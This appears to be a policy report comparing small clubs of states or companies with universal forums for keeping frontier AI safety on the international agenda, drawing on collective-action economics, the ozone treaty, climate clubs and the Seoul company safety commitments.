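# Small clubs or universal forums: which better keeps frontier AI safety on the international agenda?

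## Why the number of parties matters

Since 2023, governments have discussed the catastrophic risks of advanced AI in forums as small as the Group of Seven (G7) and as large as the United Nations, and in a series of AI summits that began with 28 countries. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes from companies in a handful of countries, but an accident or attack involving such a model could harm people anywhere. Governments that want an agreement must therefore choose how many others to include. A small group may agree on more and stay on the subject, but it may leave out countries whose consent or restraint the agreement needs. Scholars of international relations have debated the same choice for decades in trade, arms control and environmental policy, and much of the thinking about AI forums draws on that debate.

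Suppose a government has drafted a one-page safety text. Signatories would stop any company on their territory from releasing a frontier model until outside testers had checked whether the model gives real help in making a biological weapon and whether its operators can reliably shut it down. The government could send the text to a coalition of the willing, nine states that already share its views. All nine might sign within weeks without changing a word, but the text would bind very few developers if the leading ones work elsewhere. The government could instead take it to the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Most leading developers are based in the United States, so a single US objection could soften the text for everyone. Or the government could table it in the UN General Assembly, whose 193 members include China. Delegations from poorer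 countries would ask, with good reason, what the text does about their own access to the technology, and the sponsor would have to decide how many paragraphs on access to accept in return for its own two demands.

The nine states form a club, a group of states, companies or both that restricts membership and whose members accept shared commitments. Some clubs also reserve benefits for members. The General Assembly is a universal forum, open to every state on equal terms. Its breadth, the number of states that belong, gives it a strong claim to legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a body's right to set rules, even by those who had no part in making them. Reach is the share of frontier AI development that a commitment covers, and a group of two can have far more of it than a group of fifty. The difference between breadth and reach matters most for middle powers, states with diplomatic or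 economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, France, Norway, Japan and Singapore. They can bring many states together on their own, but they cannot supply much reach.

Because "AI safety" can cover almost anything, this report uses "frontier safety priorities" to mean the catastrophic risks of frontier AI: loss of human control over AI systems, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and large-scale cyberattack. Governments have jointly acknowledged some of these risks. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, whose signatories accepted that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Disinformation falls outside the frontier safety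 priorities, but many governments would rank it above all of them, and that disagreement is a large part of the difficulty of keeping those priorities on the international agenda.

### The case for small numbers

The best-known argument that group size matters comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) quotes its most repeated sentence, which says that "the larger the group, the farther it will fall short" of supplying the best amount of a shared good. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a state loses 10 by restraining itself, and that its restraint produces a gain of 100, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of five, the state gets back 20 and has a reason to act alone. In a group of twenty, it gets back only 5 and does better to free-ride, leaving the effort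 to the other nineteen while still collecting its share of the benefit.

The arithmetic depends on members dividing the gain among themselves. Protection from an engineered pandemic does not shrink when another country enjoys it too, so extra members reduce no one's share, as Olson's critics have stressed. But members are still tempted to leave the burden to others, and bargaining is still harder with more parties. The G7 has 21 pairs of members, a group of nine has 36, and the UN has 18,528, and each pair has its own quarrels and possible side-deals. Falkner adds that a few negotiators behind closed doors find it easier to build trust and have less of an audience to posture for.

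The small-group remedy is called minilateralism, which means cooperation among the smallest group of states thought able to solve a problem. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with popularising it, but the two men meant different things by it. Kahler's article, *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), concerned the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945. In his account, these always set conditions for joining, but ones that weaker and poorer states could hope to meet. His notes follow the world trade rounds, in which coalitions such as the Cairns Group of farm exporters bargained inside a much larger membership. His definition of minilateralism, which Falkner quotes, was a "system of governance through great power collaboration", and he meant a way of running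 large institutions as much as an alternative to them.

In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím argued for negotiating in small groups of countries. He pointed out that the last successful global trade deal dated from 1994 and called the attempt to get nearly 200 countries to agree a fool's errand. He proposed finding a "magic number" for each problem, "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He suggested the G20 for trade, since its members made up 85 per cent of the world economy, and about twenty countries for climate change, since the top twenty polluters produced 75 per cent of emissions. For nuclear proliferation he counted 21. He expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that any country willing to follow the rules could join later.

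Naím chose members by their weight in the problem. By that test, the "magic number" of countries for frontier AI would be very low, perhaps two, and the group would have to include the United States and China even if either was reluctant. A coalition of nine like-minded states is instead brought together by willingness. Falkner found in climate policy that a club of the major emitters inherits the disagreements that blocked the universal talks, while a club that excludes reluctant states agrees on more but covers less of the problem. People who recommend "small groups" for AI do not always make clear which kind they want.

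Another argument for small membership concerns enforcement. Scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any punishment for breaking them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) challenges this conclusion with a story about school orchestras. A board member finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States may likewise keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little change. To correct for this, the paper measures a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes its parties do what they would not have done anyway.

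They then asked what it takes to sustain a deep treaty. In their model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent, and each gains in the short run by cheating on any agreed cut. If the treaty asks for a 5 per cent reduction, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. This gives a reason for clubs that does not depend on the number of members. A group that leaves out the states most likely to cheat loses their contribution, but the remaining states can set a deeper rule and enforce it. They wrote "We do not know" about whether states really face this choice between depth and breadth.

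### When parties may promise different amounts

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that in a large class of cases states do not have to choose between a treaty with many members and a strict one. He began with a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote on a single limit for all, and the median state's preference wins. With all eleven inside, the limit is the one the sixth state prefers. With only the five greenest inside, it is the third state's, which is much stricter. Gilligan attributed the whole result to the single limit. If two states care about a shared sea and a third does not, he argued, admitting the third need not oblige the first two to pollute more, because the third wants a loose limit for itself and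 has no wish to see its neighbours pollute more. A treaty can give the two a strict limit and the third a looser one that still requires it to pollute less than before.

His formal model lets each state *i* set its own level of pollution *x*, with an ideal level *z* for itself and an ideal of zero for everyone else:

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ² (summed over all the other states)

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. In one example, four states have an ideal level of 1 and a fifth, reluctant state has an ideal of 2, so total pollution without a treaty is 6. A treaty among the four lowers the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five lowers it to about 2.2. The broader treaty is also deeper here because the reluctant state's cut, though only from 2 to 1.34, gives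 the others enough in return to cut much further themselves.

This reply has two limits that matter for AI. Gilligan's model assumes unanimity, so if the reluctant state refuses, there is no treaty for the time being. He acknowledged that this sets free-riding aside, and in his own figures the reluctant state is better off outside a treaty of four than inside a treaty of five. A country with a large AI industry could likewise prefer to stay out. The reply also works only where parties can promise different things. Countries that share a currency cannot, and signatories to a joint declaration cannot easily do so because it has one wording for all of them. A treaty with a separate schedule of duties for each state would avoid this problem. But some frontier safety rules are hard to vary by country, because once a model's weights are published under one country's lax schedule, people everywhere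 can copy it.

Later empirical work has made the trade-off look more conditional than either camp suggested. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) called the dilemma too simple, because depth has several dimensions, reflected in different design features of an agreement. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argued that large groups make shallower initial trade deals, where their preferences differ most, and expected the effect to vanish in follow-up deals. That would favour small groups only for the first agreement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes depth on paper, which can be read from the agreement, from depth in practice, which must be estimated from members' behaviour. Most AI commitments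 are so recent that only their depth on paper can be assessed.

### How a priority gets lost

Dilution is the weakening or crowding out of a priority as more parties and subjects enter a negotiation. Consensus causes the weakening. When every party must agree to the same text, the party that wants the least determines how strong it is, and each new party may want even less. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution. Its members reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution went on rising. Majority voting removes the veto, but as Gilligan observed, a state that loses a vote in an international body can decline to sign.

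Frontier safety can be crowded out even when nobody objects to making it a priority. A summit lasts two days, and a communiqué that ministers will read has room for perhaps a dozen topics. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) listed twelve dangers that policymakers and researchers in richer countries associate with AI, including algorithmic discrimination, mass surveillance, unemployment and autonomous weapons. Three belong to the frontier safety priorities: easier access to biological and nuclear weapons, weaker security in cyberspace, and a superintelligence that acts against its makers' interests. Klein and Patrick add that policy discussions in the Global South have focused more on opportunities for development. A forum that admits those countries on equal terms will rightly spend time on their concerns, and a text about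 bioweapon testing may end up as a clause in a declaration about digital inclusion. The clause may be just as strong as it would have been in a club's text, but it will have lost the ministers' attention, and probably the budget and the follow-up meeting too.

Agenda capture differs from dilution in that a member, host or interest with other aims takes over a forum's programme. It can happen in a small forum. Suppose the chair of a seven-member group rotates each year and the incoming chair wants foreign investment in data centres. That chair could cut the safety session to half an hour, even though no country has joined and nobody has weakened the wording of a text. Organisers can limit dilution by restricting the membership or the list of subjects, but neither step helps much against a host who controls the programme. Protection against capture has to come from fixed terms of reference,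 a standing secretariat or a work plan that outlasts the chair.

### Depth times reach

In an invented example, five states, A to E, negotiate over frontier AI. Each has a preferred level of stringency, from 0 (carrying on as before) to 10 (very strict limits), and for simplicity none will go above its preference without some inducement. A prefers 9 and hosts 5 per cent of frontier development. B prefers 8 and C prefers 7, and each hosts 10 per cent. D prefers 3 and hosts 45 per cent, and E prefers 2 and hosts 30 per cent. A crude measure of an agreement's effect is its stringency multiplied by the share of development it covers.

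| Arrangement | Stringency | Reach | Stringency × reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, one text, unanimity | 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| A, B and C only | 7 | 25% | 1.75 |
| A to D, with D at its own preference | 3 | 70% | 2.10 |
| A to D, with D brought up to 5 | 5 | 70% | 3.50 |
| All five, each at its own preference | 2 to 9 | 100% | 3.90 |

The club of three writes a text more than three times as strict as the universal one but achieves less. The margin is narrow, and the club would come out ahead if its members hosted 29 per cent of development instead of 25. If D joins at its own preferred strictness, the gain over the universal text is slight. If the other three can bring D up to 5, the result is twice what the club manages alone, even though A, B and C have to come down from 7. D would need a reason to move those two points, which could be a benefit only members enjoy, such as shared testing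 facilities or a secure supply of chips, or penalties on outsiders. The Gilligan-style treaty in the last row, which has a separate commitment for each state, scores highest, provided that D and E would rather sign than stay out while the others sign.

The multiplication treats danger as proportional to the development left uncovered. If a single reckless developer is enough for a catastrophe, the club of three's score of 1.75 is too high, because the club leaves out most of the places where one could begin. For the universal text, a stringency of 2 may amount to an annual report that changes nobody's conduct, in which case the product should be close to zero even with full reach. Strict rules in A, B and C may also push projects to D and E, which lowers the club's reach after it has signed. The product leaves out whether members comply, and the tariff model gives reason to expect more cheating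 at a stringency of 7 than at 2. It also leaves out effects over time. A club's text can become the draft that a wider forum adopts three years later, but it can also harden outsiders against anything the club proposes. That second danger is a matter of legitimacy, which the share of development covered does not measure.

Comparing real forums therefore requires answering the same questions about each. Who belongs, and did they get in because of their influence, because they were willing, or by right? Which catastrophic risks does its text name, if any? How much does it commit the parties to beyond what they were already doing? How much of frontier AI development does it cover, regardless of how many countries belong? Who accepts it, among both the signatories and those who had no seat? Does it last when the host changes or a government falls?

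## Climate clubs and the ozone treaty

Countries can free-ride on each other's emission cuts because greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere. The ozone layer posed a similar problem in the 1980s, when chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans were damaging it for everyone. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased those chemicals out. By contrast, the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, and hardly any new countries agreed to accept limits. Economists trying to explain the difference have worked out why groups of willing states tend to stay small and what can make them grow.

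### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

No court can force a state to join or stay in a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett therefore looked for self-enforcing treaties, meaning no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In one version of his model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he assumed that members always keep their promises, which left only the question of who would join.

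In a simple model of ten equal states, each can spend 1 on cutting pollution, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone would spend 1 to get 0.3 back, so without a treaty no state contributes. If all ten contribute, each spends 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2.

Members of a treaty decide together whether to contribute. With three members, each would contribute 1 and receive 0.9, so the treaty is not worth carrying out. With four, each receives 1.2 and gains 0.2. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three stop contributing and the leaver loses its gain of 0.2, so all four stay. A fifth state would gain 0.5 by joining, since it would receive 1.5 and contribute 1, but it gains 1.2 by staying out and contributing nothing. It therefore stays out, as do the other five outsiders, and each of the six gains six times as much as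 a member.

In Barrett's model the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to one state, here 1 divided by 0.3. The number of states in the world does not enter the formula, so adding ninety more states to the example would not bring in a fifth member. Changing the benefit does change the size, with a discouraging pattern:

| Benefit to each state from one contribution | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten contribute | Total gain from the stable treaty |
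|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

All ten states sign only when the treaty would gain them little. The more states could gain from full cooperation, the smaller the share of that gain a voluntary treaty secures. Barrett drew the same conclusion for the world's roughly 200 states.

The numbers depend on the form of the model. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example based on Barrett's earlier work, in which ten countries choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. Only three countries sign. Their treaty raises the world's net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. FAO concluded that treaties with many signatories probably require little more than states would do without them. Downs and colleagues suspected much the same of treaties that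 everyone obeys. However, Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that the consensus that voluntary coalitions must be small rested on particular formulas for costs and benefits. Using a more general method, they showed that large coalitions are possible.

Outside such special cases, the fifth state will join only if its incentives change. Whatever the others do, a state loses 0.7 by joining, because it contributes 1 and gets 0.3 of that back. If every outsider faces a penalty of 0.7 or more, all ten states join and none incurs the penalty.

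The size of the penalty, though, may depend on how many states impose it. Suppose that each member can impose a cost of 0.1 on each outsider, say by restricting trade. A club of four imposes 0.4, which is too little to attract a fifth member. The penalty reaches 0.7, which is enough to attract another state, only when the club has seven members. The club then grows to ten by itself, but a club of four cannot reach seven by adding one state at a time. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) made the same point in general terms, that with trade sanctions each state prefers to join once a significant number of others have. Founders of a club with penalties therefore need large markets, or enough states willing to join at the same time.

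### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus put a penalty of this kind into a model of the world economy. The model has 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as the United States, China and India, and others groups, such as the European Union and tropical Africa. Club members promise to keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits, and they charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

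Most earlier proposals had tied the tariff to the carbon emitted in making each product. Nordhaus thought such duties were complicated and would bring in few new members, because most emissions come from activities that don't involve international trade. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff applies regardless of a product's carbon content because it is meant to make staying out of the club expensive.

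Nordhaus's worked example concerns the United States, with a carbon price of $25 per ton and all other high-income countries already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and save it $10.7 billion in climate damage. Staying out would cost only $0.3 billion and still save $7.3 billion, leaving it $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. About 70 per cent of that change comes from gains on the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and those gains shrink as the outsiders join. Once every other country has joined, the remaining incentive is the cost of being the only one left out, which Nordhaus put at $10 billion a year for the United States under a 2 per cent tariff.

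He ran the model for all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. For each, he searched for a stable coalition, one in which no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

| Carbon price per ton | No tariff | Low tariff | Higher tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | No members | All 15 regions from 2% | All 15 |
| $25 | No members | 9 regions at 1% | All 15 from 2% |
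| $50 | No members | About 3 at 2%, unstable | 13 regions at 6% |
| $100 | No members | Few | About 4 at 9%, unstable; never all 15 |

Without a tariff, the club in Nordhaus's model had no members at any carbon price. When he started the model from Kyoto's original membership without penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. A 2 per cent tariff was enough to bring in the whole world at a carbon price of $25 per ton, which was about his central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. With everyone in, that price would have cut emissions by 18 per cent, and a price of $50 by 36 per cent.

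The row for $100 shows that founders can ask for too much. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. With so few members, the tariff also applied to little of the outsiders' trade. Nordhaus explained the difficulty with a large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage. On its own, it would set a carbon price of $2.50 when the global damage per ton is $25, and $10 when the damage is $100. To join, it must raise its price to the full $25 or $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. Deeper tariff cuts had the same problem in the model by Downs and colleagues.

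The model's regions also differed in how often they joined. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent of cases, the European Union in 83, the United States in 70, China in 63 and South Africa in 45. When global damage was $25 per ton, the regions' preferred targets ranged from $9 for South Africa and $14 for China to $38 for the European Union and $40 for the Middle East.

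The results depend on assumptions that favour the club. The model assumes that outsiders never retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted trade law amended to forbid retaliation. It also assumes that each region follows its national interest as economists calculate it, and it covers only one period. Nordhaus ruled out payments between members because a majority can always propose a new division of the gains at the expense of the rest, so no division is stable. He warned that the danger to the open trading system was serious, and that governments should attempt such a club only if the climate benefits were clear.

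Later modellers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Using a trade model with many industries and international supply chains, Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour found that carbon taxes at the border do little against free-riding. Tariffs that punish non-membership could achieve a substantial part of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on which large economies start the club. Nordhaus had fixed the carbon price before asking who would join, whereas Bourany (2024) chose the carbon tax, the tariff and the membership together, in a model whose countries differ in income, energy supply and exposure to climate change. Sælen's *Side-payments* simulated the alternative that Nordhaus had excluded, in which a few enthusiastic countries pay others to join.

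### How the ozone treaty reached every state

The Montreal Protocol used both a trade penalty and payments. Two dozen states and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and the number of signatories later rose to 46. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The treaty also provided for restrictions on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could trade in these substances only with other non-members, and there were fewer of those every year. The treaty exempted non-members that could show they were meeting its limits anyway.

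Poorer countries reasonably complained that rich countries had produced most of the chemicals, and that the treaty now asked countries with few refrigerators to give up the cheapest way of making them. The original text allowed developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund through which industrialised countries would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They promised to enlarge it from $160 million to $240 million for its first three years if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and industrialised countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

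Barrett argued that the payments made the penalty fair, because some countries may damage a shared resource without having much interest in protecting it, and a threat alone would force them to pay for what others want. The payments also changed the enforcement problem, since the treaty then had to keep rich countries paying into the fund as well as cutting ozone-depleting chemicals.

The threat was credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. If factories making the chemicals moved to countries outside the treaty, members would lose the industry and the ozone layer would be no better protected. Economists call this movement leakage, and a trade ban prevented it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members warned it that they might restrict its trade, and that was enough. The ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them never took effect because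 the members did not need it. When Barrett wrote, no government had challenged the treaty's trade rules at the World Trade Organization, although he thought they obviously conflicted with its principle of non-discrimination.

Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change. According to Barrett, the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its costs that every industrialised country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. In the ten-state example, this is like a contribution that costs 1 and returns more than 1 to the contributor. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving, but it did not have to overcome strong free-riding among its richest members. Making nearly any product emits greenhouse gases, so a comparable trade rule would have to cover nearly all trade. Montreal is therefore good evidence that a trade penalty and a fund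 can turn a club of industrialised countries into a universal treaty, but weaker evidence that they could do so where the leading states have much to lose from restraint.

### A climate club without a penalty

In 2021 the German government proposed an open climate club whose members would work towards common carbon pricing and shared border measures, a plan fairly close to Nordhaus's idea. Little of this remained by the time the G7 endorsed a Climate Club at its Elmau summit in June 2022. The terms of reference that the G7 adopted that December describe an open forum for countries that support the 2015 Paris Agreement. Members compare their climate policies, discuss standards for low-carbon steel and cement, and help developing countries find technical support for cleaner industry. The club has no minimum carbon price or tariff on outsiders.

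The club opened fully at the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, with 36 members and chaired by Germany and Chile. Kenya and Indonesia had joined, but China and India had not. It grew quickly because joining required very little of members, and it does not meet Nordhaus's definition of a climate club. The European Union introduced a carbon charge on some imports independently of the club, but Nordhaus expected this kind of carbon duty to have little effect on participation.

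Falkner and two colleagues later sorted climate clubs into three types. Normative clubs commit members to an ambition in the hope that others will follow. In bargaining clubs, large emitters try to settle what universal talks cannot. Transformational clubs change the incentives of outsiders through benefits or penalties. Governments have found the first two types much easier to set up. The G7's Climate Club is mostly normative, and critics of such clubs say they add meetings without adding commitments. That criticism is fair if clubs are judged by the depth of their commitments. But a forum on steel standards may be useful if it prepares rules that members later enforce, and it is too early to say whether the G7 club will do that.

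Critics of transformational clubs also object that rich countries would write the rules and then use their markets to impose them. Nordhaus's own results partly support this objection. Regions were worse off than with no club in 12 per cent of the cases he modelled, and South Africa and the former Soviet states in his Eurasia region lost most often, because their economies use a lot of carbon. He would have exempted the poorest countries, and he found that every region, including South Africa, would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no club. But a state can prefer a club to no club and still resent having had no part in writing its rules. In 2012 the political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed "inclusive minilateralism", a climate council small enough to bargain but with seats for the most vulnerable countries as well as the most responsible and the most capable. The ozone fund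 applied a similar principle to money by giving developing countries half the seats on its committee.

AI safety rules already face the same complaint. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues noted in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that developing countries may see safety requirements as slowing their access to AI, much as they once feared that emission limits would slow their industrialisation.

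### When one outsider is enough

Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a club that halves 80 per cent of the world's emissions achieves 80 per cent of what the whole world would achieve by halving all of them. Harm from frontier AI may not be cumulative in this way if a single developer outside the club is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this difference its standard form in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He observed that economists had usually taken the supply of a shared good to be the sum of what each person contributes. Under a weakest-link rule, the supply is the smallest individual contribution, so any one person can limit the supply for everyone, as when a dyke protects a village only up to its lowest point. Under a best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and only the best one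 matters. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* later grouped global problems in the same way, treating single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts separately.

The ten-state example changes under a weakest-link rule, where each state still contributes 1 but receives 3 if all ten contribute and nothing otherwise. When all ten are in, a state that leaves saves 1 but loses 3, so it stays even without a penalty. But a club of nine achieves nothing, and each member loses 1.

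No state in this version wants to free-ride, but the treaty can still fail because a state will not contribute if it doubts that the others will. It can expect to break even only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that all nine others will contribute. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 89 per cent sure of each one. With only two other states, 58 per cent would be enough. A smaller group helps here because each state has fewer others to trust. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

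A reluctant state has much more power under this rule. Suppose the tenth state would receive only 0.8 from full cooperation, so joining would leave it 0.2 worse off. Under summed effort, the others could go on without it. Under this rule they must persuade it, because a club of willing states is no substitute for a deal with that state. Since the other nine stand to gain 18 in total, it can ask for far more than 0.2.

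Frontier AI is probably somewhere between these cases, because a developer outside the club creates a chance of catastrophe, not a certainty. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous model and each, without rules, has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 40 per cent. A club that removes the risk from eight of them lowers it to just under 10 per cent, so covering 80 per cent of the developers removes about three quarters of the danger. The reduction is nearly proportional because small independent risks almost add up, as emissions do. But if the eight are careful, with a 1 per cent chance each, and the two outsiders are reckless, with 20 per cent each, the total is about 41 per cent and the club lowers it only to 36. A club that selects members by willingness is likely to look more like the second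 case, because the developers most ready to accept testing are often already doing it.

The frontier safety priorities follow different patterns. Help with biological weapons is close to a weakest-link problem once a capable model's weights are public, because an attacker needs only one such model. Large-scale cyberattack is more like summed effort, since the damage grows with the number of attackers and unprotected systems. However, attackers will move to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, which limits what a partial club can achieve. Loss of control fits the weakest-link pattern if a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm, but learning how to control such systems is a best-shot problem. Blomquist and colleagues gave formal verification, mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, as an example of a breakthrough that everyone could use. A small group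 could do that work if it shared the results.

These judgements apply only to developers that can build dangerous models. If there are three, a club of three can solve the weakest-link problem, and the other 190 states need not join at first. As the cost of building such models falls, more developers will be able to build them, and the club will offer less protection unless it admits newcomers. Nordhaus raised a related problem for climate change. If crossing a threshold would cause unlimited damage, many different combinations of national cuts could keep the world below it. He thought such an arrangement might survive one country's departure but not several countries coming and going, and he left the question out of his model.

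### What members could withhold

If an AI agreement needs reluctant states to join, its founders will want something like the ozone treaty's trade rules. Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club are a useful check: there must be a resource that members can share, each member must gain even after paying its dues, the club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to itself, and no member should want to leave.

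Advanced chips meet part of this test. They are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, and a state needs very many of them to build frontier models. Exporting governments already restrict chip sales, but mostly to hold back rivals, and they seldom offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. A chip club would differ from Nordhaus's climate club because his tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, whereas refusing to sell chips costs the seller money and encourages the buyer to develop its own. The threat would be strongest in the club's early years, so founders would have a reason to offer chips in return for inspections before the buyer has an alternative.

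Access to models is easier to withhold, because a company can close an account in seconds. Losing access would matter to middle powers that have no frontier developer, but much less to states that have one, and a safety agreement most needs the restraint of those states. Any good model with public weights would also reduce the value of membership.

The closest parallel to the ozone treaty may be a ban on selling models in members' own markets unless they have passed the agreed tests, as some draft AI treaties would require. Blomquist and colleagues warned of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. This resembles leakage, and it would give members the same selfish reason to enforce a ban, since their own companies would otherwise lose business to untested competitors. Such a ban would put pressure on commercial developers abroad, but it would do little about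 a military programme or a group that gives its model away.

Members should be wary of reserving safety techniques for themselves, even though these look like an obvious membership benefit. Under a weakest-link rule, members are only as safe as the least careful developer outside the club, and withholding better methods from that developer puts members in more danger. Blomquist and colleagues pointed out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so members may have security reasons not to publish all of it. Tests, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability, so a club could give those away while charging for chips.

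## Pledges made by AI developers alone

A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, so they could in principle form a club to restrain frontier AI without any governments. Developers have been trying to form one since 2023. They know more about their own models than any government does, and a few dozen people could agree on a text. But they compete for the same customers, and each would gain if its rivals slowed down while it carried on.

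### What the developers promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical guidance, such as a brief on what a company's safety framework should contain, and in 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, reports that members agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement concerns national security and public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its scope is very close to the frontier safety priorities,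 although loss of control would have to be counted as a dangerous capability.

In February 2026 the forum reported that members had successfully shared such information, but it did not disclose which firms had done so, what kinds of incident they had reported, or how many warnings they had exchanged. Still, this kind of cooperation can probably survive without enforcement, because a firm gives up little by sending a warning and every member benefits from hearing that someone has found a way round a common safeguard.

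In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, which could mean giving up a profitable model. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies signed later.

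AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each company to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, during training. Each company also had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain with examples how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They were to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

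One paragraph of the commitments covers labelling AI-generated images, research on societal risks and building AI to meet the world's greatest challenges. Nearly all the rest concerns severe risks from frontier models, so narrow membership kept the focus on frontier safety, at least in the text.

The weaknesses come from leaving the decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. Gilligan's treaty also had a separate level of restraint for each party, but all the parties had to accept the whole list, whereas under the Seoul commitments a company can set and change its own terms without the others' agreement.

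### How many kept the promise

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps an index of the published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the other nine. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

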